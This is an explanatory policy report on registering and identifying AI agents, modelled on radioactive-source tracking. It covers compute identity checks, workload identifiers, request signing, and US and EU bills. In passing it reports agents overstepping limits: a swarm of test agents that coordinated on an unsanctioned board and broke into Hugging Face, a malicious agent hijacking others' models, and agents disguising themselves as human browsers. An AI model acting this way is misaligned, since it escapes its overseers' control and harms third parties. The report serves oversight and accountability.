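The company that sells access to a model is in the best position to control who can obtain an agent. If the model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps it on servers it controls, the agent has to send the developer a request for every decision it makes. The developer therefore deals with the agent far more often than an iridium supplier deals with a radiographer, and it can cut off access at any moment. Some developers already check identities. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring a government-issued identity document before letting an organisation's software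 use some of its most advanced models.

But the developer's customer is often another business, which builds a product on the model and sells it to the people who run the agents, so the developer would have to rely on that business to know its users. An operator can also spread an agent's work over several developers' models, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done. The NSTS deals with a similar problem by adding up what a licensee has bought from every supplier. Model developers have no shared record of that kind, so each sees only the work done by its own models.

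Hosting companies are worse placed because the controlling software is a small program that will run on an old laptop or the cheapest rented machine, and to the host it looks much like any other program that sends and receives web traffic. Banks must verify their customers by law, so a card payment can connect an account to a person, but the bank sees only that the customer paid a model developer forty dollars. A stolen card leads to the wrong person, and an operator who uses a free service or a home computer may leave no payment record.

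### Identity checks on computing customers

The most developed proposals concern companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. In 2023 the policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that these companies adopt "know your customer" checks like those in banking. Customers who rent more than a certain amount of computing power would have to prove their identity, and the provider would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can cut off a customer's access at any time, while a seller can't take back a chip that has shipped.

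The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would make American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model that could be used for cyberattacks. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks rest on a 2021 order, but the department had not finalized them by the end of 2025. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department restrict foreigners' use of advanced chips over the internet as it restricts exports of the chips themselves. Both measures apply to foreign customers, so they would do little to identify an American who runs an agent on an American server.

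A threshold designed to catch the training of large models would also miss nearly all agents. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the model) for every token, or piece of a word, that it writes. If it uses 100 billion parameters at a time, each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second for a whole year would write about 1.6 billion tokens, which comes to

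1.6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²⁰ operations.

California's training threshold is 10²⁶ operations, so an operator would have to run more than 300,000 of these agents for a year to reach it. Agents also read a great deal of text, but even if reading multiplied each agent's computation by ten, the operator would still need about 30,000 of them.

Lowering the threshold would cover more agents but also many ordinary businesses, and operators could avoid it fairly easily. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so it is hard to divide among providers. Separate agents barely need to communicate, so an operator could rent a little computing from each of twenty companies and stay below the limit at all of them. Category 3 sources pose the same aggregation problem, but here there is no shared register that could add up the computing rented from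 each company.

Even a perfect identity check would establish less than a radioactive materials licence does. The licence shows the seller that a regulator has examined the buyer and approved them for that kind of material, up to a set amount. An identity check confirms only that a cloud company's customer is who they claim to be. That would be enough to trace an agent back to a responsible party after something went wrong, which is most of what a register needs. But it wouldn't stop an incompetent or malicious customer who was willing to give their real name.

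### Models that anyone can download

These checks all require a seller. Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In late 2026, the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed models.

A downloaded model has no seller who can later tell a regulator where it is. The website may have logged an internet address, but the person who downloaded the file can copy it to another computer or post it elsewhere without the developer knowing. A supplier that sells a caesium source can at least name the first buyer. A single download can also supply any number of people, whereas Delhi University could supply the scrap dealers with only one irradiator.

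The lag also limits how long control over closed models can last. If the lag is six months and a closed model gains an ability in January that worries a regulator, a downloadable model may well have it by July. Once it does, checking the closed model's customers no longer keeps that ability from anyone. The lag is an average over many kinds of task, so the regulator would have longer in some areas and hardly any time in others.

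Open models don't remove every supplier, at least for now. The largest need more memory than an ordinary home computer has, so most people who want to use one rent a suitable machine or pay a company to run the model for them. These companies know who pays them. But a customer who dislikes one company's questions can take the same model to another, perhaps in another country, which isn't possible when a single developer controls the model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec researchers uncovered a malicious agent in October 2026 that hijacks other people's AI models. Customer checks would also do little about this agent.

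Supply control still looks worthwhile for the strongest closed models. Only a few companies make them, those companies already have accounts for their direct customers, and an agent that depends on one model stops working if that model's developer refuses its requests. New and dangerous abilities will probably appear in these models first, so checks there would give everybody else some months to prepare. Besides being inconvenient, strict checks would give an operator with something to hide a reason to switch to a downloadable model sooner.

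The case for a register that relies on sellers gets weaker with time. Making cobalt-60 still takes a reactor, but the hardware needed to run a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, and small new models can often do what only large ones could before. More operators will therefore be able to run capable agents on their own machines. The register would then cover the newest closed models fairly well, but a shrinking share of everything else.

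## Registering each item and the person who answers for it

A regulator that checks buyers learns who may hold dangerous material, but not who has which capsule. For decades American regulators had only their licence files. The NRC explains that a licence usually sets the largest quantity its holder may possess at one time and does not list individual sources. A firm allowed to hold 40 TBq of iridium-192 could have ten fresh sources in its vault or none, and its licence would be the same. If somebody found an iridium source in a ditch, the police could use the files to list every firm that might have owned it, but with the NSTS they can usually narrow that list to one.

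### A single NSTS record

The record below describes an imaginary source, using the kinds of information that the NSTS holds. The last column gives the nearest counterpart for an AI agent.

| Field | Example | Nearest counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Make | Northfield Isotopes | Developer of the product |
| Model | NI-40 | Product and version |
| Serial number | 71836 | Agent identifier |
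| Material | Iridium-192 | Underlying AI model |
| Activity and date | 3.7 TBq on 2 March 2026 | Permissions on a given date |
| Licensee | Harbour Weld Inspection, with phone and email | Operator |
| Licence number | 00-12345-01 | Operator's registration, if there is one |
| Address | The firm's depot | Machine that runs the controlling software |

Two manufacturers could use the same serial number, so identifying one capsule requires its make, model and serial number. The activity needs a date so that the NSTS can calculate the current figure, using a fixed list of half-lives. For this source, it would be about 1.45 TBq on 10 June.

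The remaining fields help trace the source to the person responsible for it. The address must be a place where the licensee uses or stores the source, not just a postal address. It can still be wrong without anyone having broken a rule, because a licensee may move a source between sites on the same licence without reporting it, and can usually take it to a temporary job as well. The imaginary source could be at a pipeline two hundred miles away while the NSTS still lists it at the depot. But a company that moves a source from one of its licences to another must report the transfer, even though the owner is the same. The NSTS therefore keeps closer track of who is responsible for a source than of where it is.

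A walker who finds the source in that ditch should stay away from it and call the police, who bring in trained responders. If the responders can read the markings, an official can look up the capsule and see which licensee last possessed it. Investigators can then call the licensee, who may not know the source is missing or may have had it stolen. If the NSTS lists the source as lost or stolen, its status returns to "active" once it is recovered.

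A capsule with illegible markings is harder to trace, but with a register like the NSTS, investigators could in principle measure the capsule's activity and compare it with the calculated activity of every registered source of the same material. That would at least narrow the search.

### What an agent register should count

Every register needs a rule about what counts as one item, and setting one can be awkward even for capsules. The American manufacturer J.L. Shepherd has a source holder, model 6810, that contains several individually sealed sources. Licensees mostly entered these in the NSTS as separate sources. After the company decided to list only the holder on its certificates, the same amount of radioactive material needed only one entry.

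A register of agents could have an entry for each model, product, operator, instance or session (the period from when an agent signs in to an online service until it signs out). To compare these units, suppose an operator starts 1,000 instances of one product at nine o'clock and stops them all at ten. At 9:40 one of them deletes a stranger's files, and the stranger notices the next morning.

| Unit | New entries that hour | What the stranger could learn |
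|---|---|---|
| Model | None, if the developer has already registered it | Who made the model |
| Product | None, if the developer has already registered it | Who made the product |
| Operator | One at most | Who ran the agents |
| Instance | 1,000 | Which instance did it, and who ran it |
| Session | From one to many thousands | When an agent signed in, and to which account |

A register of models or products would be short and easy to maintain, because each developer knows what it has released. But it would lead the stranger to a company with perhaps millions of customers, and finding the responsible customer would depend on that company's records. The developer of an open-weight model might have no relevant records.

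An entry for each operator would give the stranger the most important fact, which is who is responsible. But like a licence, it would look the same whether the operator ran one instance or a thousand, so nobody could use it to work out which instance deleted the files or whether any were still running.

An agent instance is the closest match to a capsule of radioactive material. If an operator starts a thousand instances in an hour, 77 such operators would create about as many entries in that hour as there are sources in the US records. A million operators doing this once a day would create a billion records daily. At one kilobyte each, these would fill about a terabyte, which fits on a single ordinary disk. Deciding when one instance ends and another begins is harder than storing the records. Someone would have to settle whether an instance that crashes and restarts with its old memory needs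 a new entry, and what to do when an operator copies a running agent.

The number of sessions depends on how the agents sign in. If all 1,000 share one sign-in, there is one session, but if each signs in to six services, there are 6,000. Many services already keep session records, and the stranger's storage provider would probably check those first. Collecting them all in one place would create a running record of what everybody's agents do.

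The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 suggests that a register needs more than one of these units. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a swarm of agents had broken into its systems, and OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own. For five days, no one had publicly confirmed who operated them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. If the agents had carried identifiers linked to an operator register, Hugging Face could have identified the operator at once. Investigators would still have needed records of individual instances to work out which agents did what.

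OpenAI was only testing these agents, and a register might well leave out internal tests. The NSTS similarly exempts manufacturers from reporting capsules that they keep as "bulk material" and do not plan to distribute soon. This seems reasonable for a capsule in a manufacturer's vault, but it would be a poor rule for agents that can get out of a test.

The most practical arrangement is probably to register operators centrally, have each operator list their own instances, and give every instance an identifier that leads to its operator. But an operator could keep an inaccurate list or hide it. The company that hosts the agents could keep a second list, although it might not recognise every agent on its machines.

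### Identifiers that an agent can prove

Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, are working on something close to a serial number for software. Their project is called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), where a workload is a piece of software running for a specific purpose. Many organisations already use SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), a scheme whose identifiers fit the WIMSE design.

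*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and Rosomakho, 2026) proposes treating an AI agent as a workload and giving it exactly one WIMSE identifier. The identifier starts with a trust domain, roughly the organisation or system that issues it, and ends with a path that names the workload. A bakery's agent for ordering flour might have the bakery's trust domain followed by "ordering/agent-7".

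Anyone can type an identifier, so the agent also needs a credential to prove that the identifier is its own. When an agent starts, other software gathers evidence about what the agent is and where it is running. An issuer checks this evidence and gives the agent a credential that ties the identifier to a pair of cryptographic keys. The agent keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone who has the public key can check the signature. The credential expires after a short time, and the agent has to get a new one. If the agent is working for somebody, the token it uses to access a service must identify both the agent and the person or system it is working for. This is the proposal's closest equivalent to the NSTS's licensee field.

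A thief who copies an agent's files may also copy its private key, and then two agents can prove the same identifier. Kasselman and colleagues recommend short-lived credentials partly for this reason. A stolen credential that lasts an hour is useful for an hour at most, unless the thief can also pass the issuer's checks to renew it. Special hardware can make the private key much harder to copy, but the proposal does not require it.

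Short-lived credentials help less with orphaned agents, because renewal is automatic. The issuer checks that the right program is running in the right place, so an agent whose operator left the company two years ago could still pass every hour. The Goiânia licence had much the same flaw. An issuer could require a person to reconfirm responsibility every few months, but that would be an extra rule in addition to the cryptography.

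The standards also leave the choice of unit open. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026) defines a workload as software that may consist of one or more running instances. The operator with 1,000 instances could therefore give them one identifier or 1,000. Nobody has to prove a legal name to set up a trust domain, so an identifier might lead only to a computer system whose owner is unknown.

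*Workload Identifier* (Rosomakho and Salowey, 2026) specifies the identifiers and *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) specifies the credentials, but both were still drafts in the summer of 2026. The proposal for agents was at an earlier stage, and the introduction to its February version was an empty placeholder.

Companies are also building registries for their own use. Microsoft, for example, sells Agent 365, which lists a business's agents, including some that staff set up without approval. Such a list can help the business find an agent's owner, but it covers only one organisation and outsiders can't see it.

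The US government has a similar problem on a larger scale. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reported that Doug Cossa, the chief information officer for the US intelligence agencies, told a conference in August 2026 that the government might need digital birth certificates for AI agents. He was concerned that agencies, which used to give each user as little access as possible, now give AI agents everything they need to work independently. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) adds that the government had no unified identity system across agencies and that Cossa's office planned to start testing tools in the autumn.

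"Birth certificate" is a good name for a record made when an agent starts. The record would need updating more often than a person's birth certificate, because an agent's model, permissions and operator can change within a day.

In September, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. It calls for national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous agents in government and company networks, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

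### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed American plan for a public register of agents is in a consumer protection bill, the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The bill would let people send an agent of their choice to shop, post or change settings for them on large online platforms, which would have to let the agent in on fair terms. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would run the register, which Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes as one for "trusted AI agents".

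The June draft, Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. These platforms would have to provide a special interface for agents, and an agent's provider would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use it. A provider is anyone who operates or offers such agents, including a person who runs one only for themselves. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and it or a certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft does not explicitly require the agent to wait for the result. By contrast, a buyer of Category 1 or 2 radioactive material needs a regulator's approval before the sale.

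A registered agent would have duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. It would have to protect the user's data, follow the user's directions and avoid foreseeable harm to the user. It could not favour its own interests over the user's or use the data for advertising. It would have to record its actions in real time. It could not hand its authority to somebody else's agent without the user's specific permission. Users could not waive these protections. The provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure its agents complied.

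Independent bodies that the FTC recognised could certify agents against published standards and reassess them periodically. No certifier could belong to a single provider or platform, or get most of its revenue from one. The FTC would presume that a certified agent met its duties unless somebody showed otherwise.

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that anyone can check some of this yet. She points out that there is no reliable way to record why an agent did something, and that it may be impossible to trace a bad result to one of several interacting agents. A certifier could still check simpler things, such as whether the provider sells users' data.

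If a provider or one of its agents violated these duties, the FTC could remove the provider from the register. Platforms could then refuse its agents, but the draft wouldn't require anybody to switch them off. By contrast, when a source leaves the NSTS's active list because of disposal or destruction, the source itself is no longer in use. Removed providers' agents could keep working on smaller sites. They might also keep working on large ones, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill doesn't address an agent that takes over the user's browser and visits a platform as if it were the user. If the provider was a big company, removal could also cut off all its customers' agents at once.

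Senator Mark Warner's summary of the bill, *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, refers to registered agents, but the draft text makes providers register. If the register follows the draft, the operator with 1,000 instances would need at most one registration, and none if the instances did not use the large platforms' special interfaces. OpenAI's test agents would probably not have needed one either, since no consumer had authorised them to act on a platform. The anonymous operator of MJ Rathbun might have had to register if GitHub has enough American users to count as a large platform, but could have avoided this by not using its special interface.

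The bill would create a list of providers that platforms can trust with their customers' accounts, but nobody could use the list to count the agents in the United States or find a missing one. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks a agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. If the agent were registered, the user could look up which provider to complain to, but the bill doesn't settle how to divide the loss between the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

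When the firm wrote, the bill was before the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first, so Warner would probably have to introduce it again.

### The European Union's database

The EU's AI Act, although not designed with agents in mind, requires providers of certain "high-risk" AI systems to register them in an EU database before putting them on the market. The law defines most of these systems by their purpose, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. An entry names the provider and describes what the system is for. Public authorities that use such a system must also register. Anyone can read most of the database, but entries on policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section.

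The duty to register was to begin on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone it, along with other rules for these systems, until 2 December 2027.

The database has one entry per product, and only for products with a listed purpose. If the 1,000 instances were screening job applicants, the provider would make one entry, however many businesses used the product or copies they ran, but it would make none if they were booking hotels. A general-purpose agent fits this scheme poorly because its operator can switch it between the two tasks. The AI AGENT Act would instead cover an agent that books hotels through a large platform but not one that screens applicants inside a company. Neither register would help much with an agent that no longer had an operator.

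### Who may read the register

The public can't read the NSTS, even to find out whether there is a source in their own town, because a list of the strongest sources and their addresses would help anyone planning to steal one. A licensee sees only its own records, and a regulator sees those of its own licensees. Customs staff can look up imports and exports, and every government agency can see which sources are lost or stolen. To get an online account, users must prove their identity to a notary or through an online check, even if they have already given fingerprints to work with radioactive material.

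Complete secrecy would suit agents less well, because a platform needs to know whether an agent's provider has registered, and someone in Scott Shambaugh's position needs a way to reach the operator. But a fully public register could expose a lot about the people who use agents. Depending on what it recorded, it might show that somebody was looking for a divorce lawyer or a cancer specialist, or give thieves a list of agents that can make payments.

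One answer is an identifier that can be traced to the operator only on a lawful request. The operator would prove their identity to a registrar, which would issue a random-looking identifier and keep the name private. A website could record the identifier without learning who was behind it. If the agent caused damage, the victim could take the identifier to a court and ask it to order the registrar to disclose the name. Car number plates work in a similar way. The registrar could also issue a different identifier for each website, so that websites could not compare records to track one operator's agents.

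Until 2018, anyone could usually look up the name and address of the person who had registered an internet domain. That year the EU's data protection law took effect, and the companies that register domains hid most of the personal details. People who want them now generally have to ask the company. This protects ordinary website owners, but it slows down investigators, who may then find that the name was false. The reliability of a hidden identity depends on how well the registrar checked it at registration.

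A victim often needs an answer faster than a court can provide one, so the registrar could forward messages to the operator without revealing the operator's identity. If MJ Rathbun had carried a registered identifier, Shambaugh could have asked its operator on the first day to stop it, though nothing would have made the operator reply.

A legal safeguard also depends on the government that applies it. A government that wanted to find its critics could pass a law making its own requests lawful. Splitting the information between two organisations, one holding the identifiers and the other the names, would help because neither could identify an operator alone. It would help much less if the same government could give orders to both.

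Whoever controls an agent register could also have more power than the NRC has through the NSTS. If platforms refuse unregistered agents, removing a provider from the register can shut its users' agents out of shops, banks and social networks within minutes, whereas deleting a source's record does nothing to the source. Goodman is particularly worried about giving this job to the FTC, because in 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. The draft bill lets providers appeal to the FTC if a platform turns their agents away for security reasons, but it leaves the FTC to write its own procedure for removing providers from the register.

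Under WIMSE and SPIFFE, each organisation can issue identifiers to its own agents, so no single body could cut everybody off, but none would have a complete list either. Someone who found a stray agent would depend on its issuer still existing and being willing to answer.

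## Showing identity during use

Someone who finds a stray item can look it up in a register only if the item carries an identifier. A sealed source usually has a serial number engraved on its capsule. The equipment around the capsule usually carries the trefoil, the three-bladed symbol for radiation. These markings need no power and no help from the licensee, so people can still read them decades after the licensee has gone.

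Warning symbols depend on the reader understanding them. In early 2000, scrap workers in Samut Prakan, near Bangkok, took apart a piece of an old cobalt-60 therapy machine. It carried the trefoil but no warning in Thai, and the workers didn't know what the symbol meant. Three people died. In 2007 the IAEA and the International Organization for Standardization introduced a more explicit sign, with radiating waves, a skull and a running figure on a red background. Researchers had tested it on 1,650 people in 11 countries. The sign goes inside the equipment, where people see it only if they start taking the machine apart.

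Reading a source's serial number is also dangerous. At 30 centimetres, a comfortable distance for reading small print, the Goiânia source would have delivered 1 gray, a dose that can threaten life, in about 70 seconds. Serial numbers are therefore useful mainly to trained responders.

Strangers encounter an AI agent mostly through the messages its software sends, and it has no casing on which to engrave an identifier. Ships and drones, which have to broadcast their identity, are therefore a closer comparison than radioactive sources.

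### Ships and drones

International rules require most large ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a radio transmitter designed to prevent collisions. While a ship is moving, the transmitter broadcasts the ship's identification number, position, course and speed every few seconds. Anyone nearby with a cheap receiver can pick up the signal, and satellites collect it far from land. A captain may switch the transmitter off if broadcasting would put the ship in danger, for instance from pirates.

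In *Hot Spots of Unseen Fishing Vessels* (2022), Heather Welch and colleagues reported more than 55,000 gaps in fishing vessels' signals between 2017 and 2019 that appeared deliberate and hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity. Many were near the edges of national fishing zones, where a crew may be about to fish illegally. Others were consistent with crews hiding from pirates or keeping a good fishing spot secret from competitors.

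That 6% covers only vessels that broadcast at other times. In *Satellite Mapping Reveals Extensive Industrial Activity at Sea* (2024), Fernando Paolo and colleagues compared satellite images with AIS signals and concluded that about three quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels don't appear in public tracking. Many of these vessels break no rule, because smaller ones are often exempt. Similarly, a count of AI agents that hide their identity would miss those that never identify themselves if it were based only on agents that sometimes do.

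AIS signals also carry no proof of who sent them. In June 2021 the system showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while a webcam showed it moored in Odesa. Somebody had apparently faked the track. False signals are harder to count than gaps because a good fake looks like an ordinary ship's signal.

The American Remote ID rule for drones has been in full force since March 2024. Nearly every drone that must be registered has to broadcast an identifier, its own position and the position of its pilot or take-off point. A passer-by with a phone can read the identifier, but only the authorities can match it to a name. A retailer of racing drones argued in court that the rule was an unconstitutional search, and lost in 2022.

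Radar or a camera can detect a ship or drone that broadcasts nothing. An AI agent that doesn't identify itself is harder to notice, because its requests to a website can look much like those from a person's browser.

### From a typed name to a signature

A request for a web page normally includes a user-agent string, a short text that names the software making the request. This is the weakest way for an agent to identify itself, because the sender can put any name in it. Meunier and Major (2026) add in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that even an honest agent may have a reason to use a browser's name. Many agents run on the software behind Google's Chrome browser and present themselves as Chrome so that pages display properly.

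A company can also publish the network addresses from which its agents connect. An address is much harder to fake than a name, because a website's reply goes to whoever holds that address. But many companies rent their machines from a cloud provider, which owns the addresses and may later give them to another customer. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use.

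The strongest of the three methods is a cryptographic signature on each request. Meunier, who works at Cloudflare, and Major, who works at Google, describe a protocol for this called Web Bot Auth. An IETF working group has taken it on and aims to make it an internet standard. Suppose a travel company called Finch has an agent that wants to read a hotel's web page:

1. Finch creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes the public one in a file at a standard location on its own web domain.
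2. Before the agent sends its request, its software puts together the hotel's domain, Finch's domain, the times when the signature becomes valid and expires, and a fingerprint of the key. It signs all this with the private key and attaches the signature to the request.
3. The hotel's server reads Finch's domain from the request and downloads the key file, unless it already has a recent copy.
4. The server picks out the key with the right fingerprint and checks that the signature matches the request and has not expired.
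5. The hotel decides what to do with the request.

A company that delivers web pages for the hotel can check the signature. Akamai, for example, does this on its own network and then lets each customer choose whether to allow, challenge, delay or block the agent.

The server has to look for the key only under Finch's domain. Otherwise, an impostor could first send a request under their own domain, so that the server stored their key, and then sign a second request with that key while naming Finch. A server that searched all its stored keys by fingerprint would find a match and attribute the impostor's actions to Finch.

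If the agent signs only the details listed above, anyone who intercepts the request can reuse the signature for any page on the hotel's site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a limit of 24 hours, and an agent can narrow the signature to a single page. Stolen keys are a bigger problem because the protocol has no way to cancel one immediately. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy of the key file for a day. If a thief copies Finch's private key at nine in the morning and Finch removes the matching public key at ten, a hotel that downloaded the file at 9:59 could go on accepting the thief's signatures until 9:59 the next morning.

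### What a valid signature proves

If every check succeeds, the hotel knows that somebody who holds a key published on Finch's domain signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, this doesn't establish who operates the agent, whether it is harmless or whether it has permission to do what it requests. An operator can also switch to a new domain for about ten dollars a year. Meunier and Major write that the protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

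The signature doesn't show whose instructions the agent is following either. Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, introduced a category of "signed agents" in 2025. Lee explains in *The age of agents* that these agents generally take instructions from individual users, while the platform that runs the agent's browser signs the requests. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

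If a browser platform signs all its customers' requests with the same key, an airline can't tell a customer who books flights from one who tests stolen credit cards. The airline can block the whole platform or complain to the platform, which presumably knows which customer was responsible. A service that uses such a platform can instead have its own signature, as one of Cloudflare's scanning tools does.

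The sender may not even be an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, and argues for a separate check that a model is taking part. A dangerous script would also be a problem, but a website that offered special access to agents might want to know whether the sender was an agent or a script.

It can also be unclear which agent the signature identifies. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that engineers discussed this at an IETF meeting in San Francisco. They had not always distinguished a piece of software from one running instance of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a second agent to do part of a job, and asks what a website needs to know about the second one.

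*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes a more informative identifier for each instance of an AI system. Anyone dealing with an instance could look up information such as its safety certifications or whom to contact to shut it down. Web Bot Auth doesn't require a separate identifier for each instance. A companion proposal, *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let an operator publish a card that describes an agent's purpose and how many requests to expect from it. The operator writes the card, so a website would still have to decide whether to believe it.

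An engraved serial number also lasts longer than a signature. If Finch goes bankrupt and stops paying for its domain, its key file disappears, and websites can no longer verify its agents once their stored copies of the file expire. Somebody else could then buy the domain and publish new keys under Finch's name. But if a browser platform signs the agent's requests, an orphaned agent could keep sending requests with valid signatures as long as its account stayed open.

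The Agent Name Service (ANS), another scheme built on domain names, lets software check which agent it is communicating with. ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* gives the example of a payments agent whose name combines a version number with the domain payments.example.com. A certificate connects the name to a cryptographic key, and a public log records the registration. A program can check that the agent holds the key and that its registration is current. Like Web Bot Auth, ANS establishes who the agent is and leaves whoever is dealing with it to decide what it may do. Its specifications are still drafts.

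### How many agents identify themselves

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the best survey so far of products on the market at the end of 2025. It includes 30 agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be able to carry out general tasks with limited supervision, change things through tools and work without any programming by the user. Each also had to be publicly available and either widely known or made by a major company. The sample had 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

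Seven of the researchers recorded 45 facts about each product from public documents, websites and demonstrations, and at least one other person checked every entry. The researchers then gave the companies four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent was an AI. Seven agents published both a stable user-agent string and the network addresses they used. Six used user-agent strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so their traffic looked like human browsing. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Cloudflare's first list of signed agents included three other agents, so signing was slightly more common than the sample suggests.

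The figure of 21 may overstate how many agents fail to disclose that they are AI. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behaved, so some may disclose it even though the company has not documented it. The business platforms mostly leave disclosure to their customers, who may or may not tell people. Researchers could find out whether agents identify themselves to websites by sending each one to a test site and recording what it sends.

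Resembling a human user is a selling point for some agents. According to Staufer and colleagues, the company behind Browser Use advertises that its agent browses "like a human". Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and need not follow a site's instructions to automated visitors. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

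The index counts products, so ChatGPT Agent's share of traffic could be much larger or smaller than one in thirty. Newer reports measure automated traffic but include little about how much of it is signed. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* (2026) counted nearly 8 billion requests from AI agents on one security company's network in early 2026. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, report that more than half of internet traffic no longer comes from people, but they give no figure for signatures.

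Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, traces the Cloudflare figure to requests for web pages, 57.5% of which were automated in June 2026. The automated requests include those from search engines and simple scripts as well as AI agents. Meunier and Major wrote in September that most web requests carry no signature, but that statement covers people's requests as well as agents'. The share of agent traffic that is signed is therefore unknown, though probably still small.

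### The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act

Representatives Laurel Lee, Valerie Foushee and Gus Bilirakis introduced the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, H.R. 9915, in Congress on 23 July 2026. *What the proposed Stealth Bot Prohibition Act could mean beyond AI scraping* (Brown, 2026) explains that the bill defines a bot as almost any software that accesses a website, and that it mentions AI agents by name. The bill would ban "stealth bots", which are bots that don't disclose their identity and purpose beforehand. The disclosure would have to cover what the operator plans to do with the page, such as indexing it for a search engine or training a model on it.

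The bill would not make failing to disclose illegal by itself. It would ban using a stealth bot in a way reasonably likely to "damage, impair, or burden" a site's technical or commercial operation. It would also ban intentionally disguising a bot as a human user in connection with generative AI, whether or not this harms the site.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a hotel chain charges more to customers in rich neighbourhoods. She sends 200 requests that appear to come from ordinary browsers in different places. If she uses a simple script, the requests probably won't strain the site, although the chain might argue that an embarrassing result would damage its business. She may break the law if she gives the same job to an agent built on a language model, even if it sends very few requests.

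The bill would rely partly on an accurate user-agent string, which is the easiest identifier to fake. Like the AIS rules for ships, it would make lying riskier but no harder. An operator worried about being caught could still identify its agent as Chrome, and the website would need another way to detect this.

The bill was still with the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in late September. It has the same January deadline as the AI AGENT Act.

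### The case for anonymous access

Brown lists several groups with legitimate reasons to hide their identity. Journalists investigate companies without warning them, lawyers collect evidence from websites before anyone can remove it, and security researchers look for weaknesses. A company that knew a request came from a study of price discrimination could show the researcher its fairest prices, so identification would ruin the experiment. Fishing crews have a similar reason when they switch off AIS to avoid pirates or competitors, but crews fishing illegally can use the same excuse.

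Private users have more to lose, because an agent's instructions can reveal more than a list of the pages it visits. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Websites could work out most of this if they could link the agent's visits. Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key represent a company, a role or a piece of software, never an individual, but someone who runs an agent under their own domain name may be its only user.

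People who run websites also have reason to complain. A publisher that receives millions of automated requests has to pay for the computing they use, and may not know whether they come from a search engine, a researcher or a company that resells its articles.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) offers a compromise. An operator first registers with an organisation that vets bots, perhaps by checking that the operator is a registered company. The bot can then prove to a website that it passed the vetting without revealing which bot it is. The proof also shows whether the same registration has already been used on that site within a set period, so the site can issue one pass per registration and limit how many requests each pass allows.

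An operator can get around the limit by registering repeatedly, so how well the limit works depends on what registration costs. If registering costs $100 and a pass allows 1,000 requests a day, an operator who wants 100,000 a day needs 100 registrations, which cost $10,000. That would deter a hobbyist but not a large company, unless the organisation noticed the repeated applications.

Websites would also give up a lot. A site couldn't use the system to block one particular bot, link its visits to each other or check what it had done. If a bot caused damage, the victim wouldn't have an individual identifier to take to court, which they would have if a registrar held the operator's name.

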